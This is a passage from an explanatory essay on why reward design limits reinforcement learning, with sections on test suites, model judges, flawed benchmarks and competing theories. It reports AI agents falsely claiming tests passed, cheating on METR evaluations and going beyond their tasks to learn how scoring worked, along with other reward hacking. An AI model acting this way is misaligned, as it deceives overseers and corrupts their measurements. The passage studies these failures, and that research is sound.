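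Adding more criteria for mistakes might help, but the researchers didn't test this. People writing a rubric before training also can't anticipate every habit the policy will develop, so somebody may need to keep reading the language model's essays and revising the rubric, as in the design loop for a robot's gait.

### Combining a test suite with a judge

A judge may be more reliable when it only has to answer a narrow question. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They first had other language models find and sort the agent's mistakes in 2,017 practice tasks. Eight types of mistake accounted for 52.1% of the wrong steps. The most common was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that they had passed without running them.

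They then restarted the agent just before mistakes of these types. It earned a reward only if the task's tests passed and a model judge confirmed that it had avoided that mistake in its next five steps. The tests alone would have rewarded an agent that lied about running them but happened to finish the task correctly, while the judge alone might have rewarded an honest agent that finished nothing.

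Restarting in the middle of a task resembles Go-Explore's method of returning to a saved point in a game. It was harder here because the researchers hadn't saved the state of each computer. They had to repeat the earlier commands and check that the outputs matched, and only 219 of 640 starting points passed.

After training, the agent made the targeted mistakes 43% to 57% less often in new situations, according to two model judges. On Terminal-Bench Lite, it scored 51.8%, compared with 47.4% for an agent trained with nearly three times as many attempts. Without the judge's reward, it scored 6.5 points lower. The 51.8% may be inflated because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose which saved version of the agent to report, though they were following the other agent's published procedure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they hadn't used for that choice, the two agents scored about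 the same, at 21.3% and 20.6%.

### Flawed tests and loose rules

The tests themselves can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Some models had also been trained on problems from the set, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

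OpenAI audited a benchmark, so its figures don't show how common such faults are in training data. But DeepSeek had trained R1 on 8,000 bug-fixing problems of the same general type. Suppose four of 16 solutions are correct and the tests wrongly reject two of them. Under GRPO, those two get the same negative advantage as the 12 solutions that don't work, so the policy becomes less likely to write either kind. Tests can also wrongly pass a program, such as one that contains the expected outputs and computes nothing.

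Even a simple formatting reward can teach a model the wrong format. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on maths questions using GRPO. The format reward only required the markers around the reasoning and the answer to be present, but the program that scored the final tests accepted each marker only once. The policy gradually learned to split its reasoning into several marked blocks, which that program did not accept.

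| Training step | Answers with a format error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125% |
| 2,000 | 2.75% |
| 2,500 | 6.875% |
| 3,000 | 46.625% |

The published examples of these answers reach the correct result, so the model could still do the maths. Rewarding only one set of markers would easily fix the fault. But it was almost invisible for the first 2,000 steps, so a designer who had stopped checking by then would have missed it.

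Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

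For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 57% if they exclude those attempts. The last two methods put the tasks within the model's time horizon but the first doesn't, although the model's behaviour is the same. METR has also investigated a more serious case, in which agents went beyond their assigned task, apparently to find out how the scoring program worked.

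### How far the range has widened

Reinforcement learning is also used in mathematics and programming, which are large and valuable fields, so reward design doesn't confine it to games, robots and chips. R1-Zero's reward was much simpler than the nine-term reward for a walking robot. Language models can also write much of the reward code for simulated robots.

Mathematics had answer keys and programming had test suites long before anyone used them to train language models, so both fields, like Atari games, came with a usable score. They meet most of the five conditions unusually well, and pre-training meets the third by making the model succeed often enough to learn. Success in these fields considerably widens the range of reinforcement learning, but it also supports the idea that the method works best where those conditions hold.

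Fast scoring still matters within programming. By early 2025, DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on larger software tasks because each evaluation took so long, and its R1 model was only modestly better at them than its previous model. By 2026, researchers could train agents on thousands of command-line tasks, so the obstacle was partly one of engineering and computing power.

Training on checkable problems could also improve a model's other work, in which case developers would need fewer rewards for that work. DeepSeek's results give this idea only limited support. During a stage that focused on reasoning, R1's AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, but its ArenaHard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

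For open-ended work, the main limit seems to be how long a policy can train before it starts to exploit the judge. R1-Zero trained on checkable answers for 10,400 steps, while DeepSeek used its helpfulness and safety rewards for only 400. The two runs had different aims, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much more DeepSeek trusted checkable answers. Stronger judges and better rubrics should allow longer training, but they can't supply information that nobody has, such as whether a particular sepsis patient would have survived with a different dose.

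## Whether reward design is the main obstacle

Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning took so long to spread beyond games and simulators. Some blame the reward, because few real tasks come with a score worth maximising. Others think many rewards are good enough and blame the learning methods or a shortage of training data. The answer affects whether a team should work on its reward, its data or its learning method, since improving one won't fix a problem with another.

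### Simple rewards in rich environments

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, come closest to saying that the choice of reward hardly matters. They suggest that intelligence and all its abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a sufficiently complex environment. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about where they are. An artificial agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, drive vehicles and persuade people to help.

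Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and discovered new openings. But Go has fixed rules and a perfect simulator, and they acknowledge that such examples are far narrower than the natural world. They also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its supporters assert it without giving specific evidence.

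Even if the hypothesis is right and many different rewards can produce capable agents, a designer still has to find one that produces an agent capable of the intended task. The pebble agent might become very intelligent, but it would use its intelligence to collect pebbles.

### Objections to a single number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that most real tasks have several objectives and that adding up the scores for each with fixed weights can rule out the best compromise. Suppose a delivery company can choose among three policies, each scored out of 10 for speed and for safety.

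| Policy | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum, with weight w on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Timid | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the weight, either the reckless or the timid policy scores at least 5, so the balanced one never wins. The geometric mean, which the tokamak researchers used, would rank the balanced policy first, so the problem in this example is the weighted sum, not the use of a single number. However, if speed and safety build up over a whole attempt, step-by-step rewards can reproduce that ranking only when the state includes the running totals.

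Vamplew and colleagues propose keeping the scores separate, learning policies for many trade-offs and letting people choose among them. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that had never weighed an animal's safety against production could detect that the trade-off was new, then ask a person or shut down safely. People would still have to decide how much the parrot's safety matters, but they could do so after seeing the options.

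They also point out that a suitable reward might exist without anyone being able to write it. Describing a squirrel as maximising its survival doesn't give an engineer a reward function that would produce squirrel-like behaviour.

### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, later gave rewards a larger part in explaining where reinforcement learning falls short. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that earlier agents mastered closed problems with precise rewards but didn't move on to open-ended problems, which have many seemingly ill-defined rewards.

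Silver and Sutton's remedy is to reward an action's measured consequences instead of an expert's opinion of it. For example, a cooking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than whether an expert liked the recipe. An expert who judges in advance may reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

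A proof checker is a much better source of reward than most measurements because it tests exactly what the designer wants. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals also includes profit, visits and likes, the kind of proxies that cause trouble in recommendation. They therefore propose a second neural network that would choose and combine signals for each user. For a user who wanted to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mix based on how satisfied the user was.

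Silver and Sutton's proposal is another version of the reward design problem, with the user's satisfaction as the fitness function. If it worked, it would automate much of the design loop and help when people's goals change. But the proposal is only a sketch, and a user may report being satisfied long before any harm becomes apparent.

### The obstacles researchers listed in 2018 and 2019

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher at Google, agrees that rewards are hard to design but calls reward hacking "the exception". He thinks policies get stuck in mediocre behaviour much more often. In one of his examples, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for forward speed learned to flip onto its back and move along that way. This worked fairly well, and the robot never discovered how to run.

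Training was also unreliable. Three of ten runs failed at the simple task of balancing a pendulum, even though the reward was dense and only the random seed differed. At that failure rate, a single failed run is very weak evidence of a bad reward. Learning was slow too. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match typical human scores on Atari games that people pick up within minutes.

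Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester list nine obstacles in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Only one is mainly about reward design, where the reward may be unspecified, involve several objectives or depend on attitudes to risk. The other eight include limited data, safety limits, information the agent can't observe, and long delays. They also say that real systems rarely have a good simulator, and that some allow only one decision an hour or even one every few months.

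A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), built the challenges into simulated control tasks. The researchers believed that a method able to handle them all could readily be used on many real problems. The reward is therefore one of nine listed obstacles, but the list doesn't show which matters most.

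### Which obstacles have eased

Two years after Irpan's post, Tessler claimed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan described. That was optimistic, but several of those problems have eased considerably since.

| Obstacle | What has improved | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Too much data needed | MEME learned Atari games with far less play than Agent57, and some robot arms learn on real hardware in one to two and a half hours | People have to help the robot arms, and health apps get few decisions from each user |
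| No good simulator | Simulators now work well for walking robots and racing drones | Cloth, cables, patients and human opponents |
| Getting stuck early | Pre-training gives language models some correct answers to learn from | Tasks on which the first attempts never succeed |
| Hidden information | Robot policies use memory to adapt to conditions they can't observe directly | A doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient |
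| Safety limits | Ace and the cooling system enforced limits outside the reward | Somebody has to know the limits and write them down |
| Delays and fast control | Tokamak policies made 10,000 decisions a second | Outcomes that take months to appear |
| Unreliable training | Larger computing budgets allow more repeated runs | Identical chip-placement runs could still succeed or fail |

Irpan noted that Boston Dynamics didn't use reinforcement learning, but by 2024 the company had reported using it in its robots. He also suggested using reinforcement learning only to refine a policy first learned in some other way, which is how developers now train language models.

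The need for data has eased less than these successes might suggest. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that AI training has become much more efficient in recent years and thinks broader and better data may explain more of the progress. For example, language models can learn a maths task from few attempts only because of their pre-training.

### How much one final reward can teach

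Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different objection in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If a model tries a maths problem 100 times and gets three correct answers, training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns before the answer. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only one number to learn from.

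The amount of information in a pass-or-fail reward depends on p, the probability of success:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. A model that succeeds half the time gets one bit from each attempt. At a 3% success rate it gets about 0.19 bits, and at 0.1% about 0.01. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains about three bits from each token for most of pre-training. A text of 10,000 tokens would therefore provide about 30,000 bits, compared with at most one bit from an attempt of the same length. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that producing an attempt also takes much more computation than processing existing text.

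But a few bits can be very useful. Picking the best of 1,024 strategies that a model already knows takes only ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This may partly explain why R1-Zero improved so much on competition maths with little more than a check of the final answer.

Over many attempts, training also tends to discourage wrong turns, even though some appear in correct attempts. If a mistake appears in 10% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones, training that compares the two groups will make it rarer. Karpathy is right that the signal is noisy, but the noise makes learning slow and expensive without preventing it.

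Silver and colleagues had answered a similar objection in 2021. They pointed out that an agent can learn to predict future rewards and use changes in its predictions as feedback along the way. It can also learn how its environment works, or watch other agents. Physical Intelligence used the first idea when it trained a network to predict how far a robot was from finishing a task.

Another solution is to reward partial progress directly. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that search for information to answer questions. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent can earn up to 0.25 more for finding relevant material. If all five attempts at a question fail, this bonus can still distinguish a promising search from a useless one. A completely wrong answer can never beat a perfect one, but the bonus can rank a worse answer above a better one. For example, an answer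 worth 0.6 with the full bonus gets 0.85, which beats an answer worth 0.8 with no bonus.

Karpathy doubted that language models could safely judge partial progress. He described a model that got perfect marks from such a judge for solutions that turned into the nonsense string "dhdhdhdh". He thought training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. The medical models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained kept improving for at least 200 steps, but even the strong judge rewarded answers that were worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover, so Karpathy's concern still stands. His concern is about reward design, because checking only the final result provides little information and a more detailed reward is easier to exploit.

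### Sorting the cases into four groups

If reward design is the main obstacle, reinforcement learning should succeed at tasks with clear rewards even without a simulator. If the main obstacle is lack of experience, it should succeed at tasks with simulators even when the reward is unclear. In the table below, a reward is clear if people largely agree on what counts as success and can measure it. Maths and writing count as having a simulator, because a language model can make as many harmless attempts as its developers can afford.

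| | Simulator, or unlimited harmless attempts | Slow, costly or dangerous attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear reward** | Most Atari games, StarCraft II, drone racing, walking robots, plasma control, balloons, maths problems | Building cooling, fitting computer parts, sepsis treatment, chip layouts scored by full design software |
| **Unclear reward** | Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo, natural movement in HumanoidBench, simulated driving, open-ended writing, chip layouts scored by the proxy cost | Recommendation, long-term health, driving on public roads |

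Most of the convincing successes are in the top left. The two groups with only one advantage have mixed results. At the top right, reinforcement learning saved energy in buildings and fitted computer parts reliably, but nobody has shown in a trial that it improves sepsis treatment. At the bottom left, Sophy learned acceptable racing manners after a lot of work on the reward, while high-scoring HumanoidBench robots moved in ways that people judged unnatural. At the bottom right, YouTube's live tests measured watch time rather than benefit to users.

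This pattern suggests that both the reward and the supply of attempts matter. The evidence is weak, though, because these are well-known cases, not a random sample. Irpan observed that researchers find it much easier to write about positive results than negative ones. Good rewards and plentiful attempts also tend to occur together, because simulators that supply the attempts also make rewards easier to write.

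Gazi and colleagues explain the successes by two features they share: plenty of interaction with the real environment or a good simulator, and an environment that changes little. They don't mention the accuracy of the reward. Gran Turismo has both features. But the simulator was just as good when the stewards were calling early versions of the agent too aggressive, so its quality can't explain why the designers had to keep changing the reward.

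### Cases that separate the explanations

The most useful cases for identifying the main obstacle are those where only one thing was missing or changed. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN had a clear reward and a perfect simulator but scored zero, and Go-Explore later succeeded with the same reward by searching differently. Similarly, AlphaStar's reward for winning was almost useless in the smaller experiment without recordings of human games. In both cases, the main obstacle wasn't a mismatch between the reward and the objective.

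Other cases suggest that reward design is the main obstacle. Pan and colleagues' highway experiment varied only the size of the networks, and the larger ones earned more reward while making the traffic worse. The hand-written HumanoidBench programs are even clearer evidence, because they earned high rewards without any learning, so a better learner could not have fixed the problem.

Cooling and sepsis show that having a simulator isn't decisive either. Neither field had a good one, and both had a measurable outcome, but a cooling policy gets quick feedback and has a safe fallback, while a sepsis policy has neither. The important factors are how much harm a mistake does and how long its effects take to appear, and a simulator is only one way to reduce both.

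Irpan had also warned that specialised methods usually beat reinforcement learning. A planner later beat it at controlling simulated balloons, and annealing often beat it at chip placement. In such fields, a better reward might improve reinforcement learning's results, but specialised methods might still be the better choice.

### How the obstacles make one another worse

Without a simulator, reward errors take much longer to find. Eureka can train up to 400 policies while searching for a good reward. If each policy needed a week's trial in a real building, the search would take nearly eight years. Designers in fields without simulators get far fewer chances to correct a reward, so they need a better first attempt.

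Designers who lack a simulator may also have to use a worse reward, as when Sony rewarded Ace for good returns instead of points won. Google's proxy cost similarly moved chip placement from the top right of the table to the bottom left, making each attempt quick but the reward less accurate.

Sparse rewards increase the amount of data needed. If a language model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success is

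1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

The model therefore learns nothing from about 85% of the groups. Rewards for partial progress would reduce that waste, but they carry the usual risk of reward hacking.

The reward can matter more as learners improve. A stronger policy may quickly find a loophole that a weak one never would, as Pan and colleagues' larger networks did. Irpan may have been right in 2018 that policies usually failed because they got stuck, but that doesn't make it true of today's language models, which start with far more knowledge and can train for thousands of steps.

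### Evidence that would favour each explanation

Most published studies change several things at once, so their results can't show whether reward design is the main obstacle. Experiments that changed only one factor and measured the results against the real objective would be more informative.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The reward is the main obstacle | A better reward fixes most failures with the same learner and data, while more training on the old reward doesn't |
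| Experience is the main obstacle | More attempts or a better simulator fixes most failures with the same reward |
| A simple reward is enough | Agents with very different simple rewards develop similar broad abilities in a rich environment, within a realistic amount of experience |
| Measured consequences are better than expert judgement | In a long randomised trial, users benefit more from an assistant trained on outcomes than from one trained on expert ratings |
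| A final reward carries too little information | Accurate feedback on each step greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to reach the same result |
| A single weighted sum is too limited | With the same data, separate scores lead to compromises that people prefer and that no fixed weights would have produced |

There may not be one main obstacle. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and either a better reward or twice as much data alone raises that to 30%, but both together raise it to 80%. Most of the improvement then comes from combining them, and a team that tested each change separately would conclude that neither helped much.
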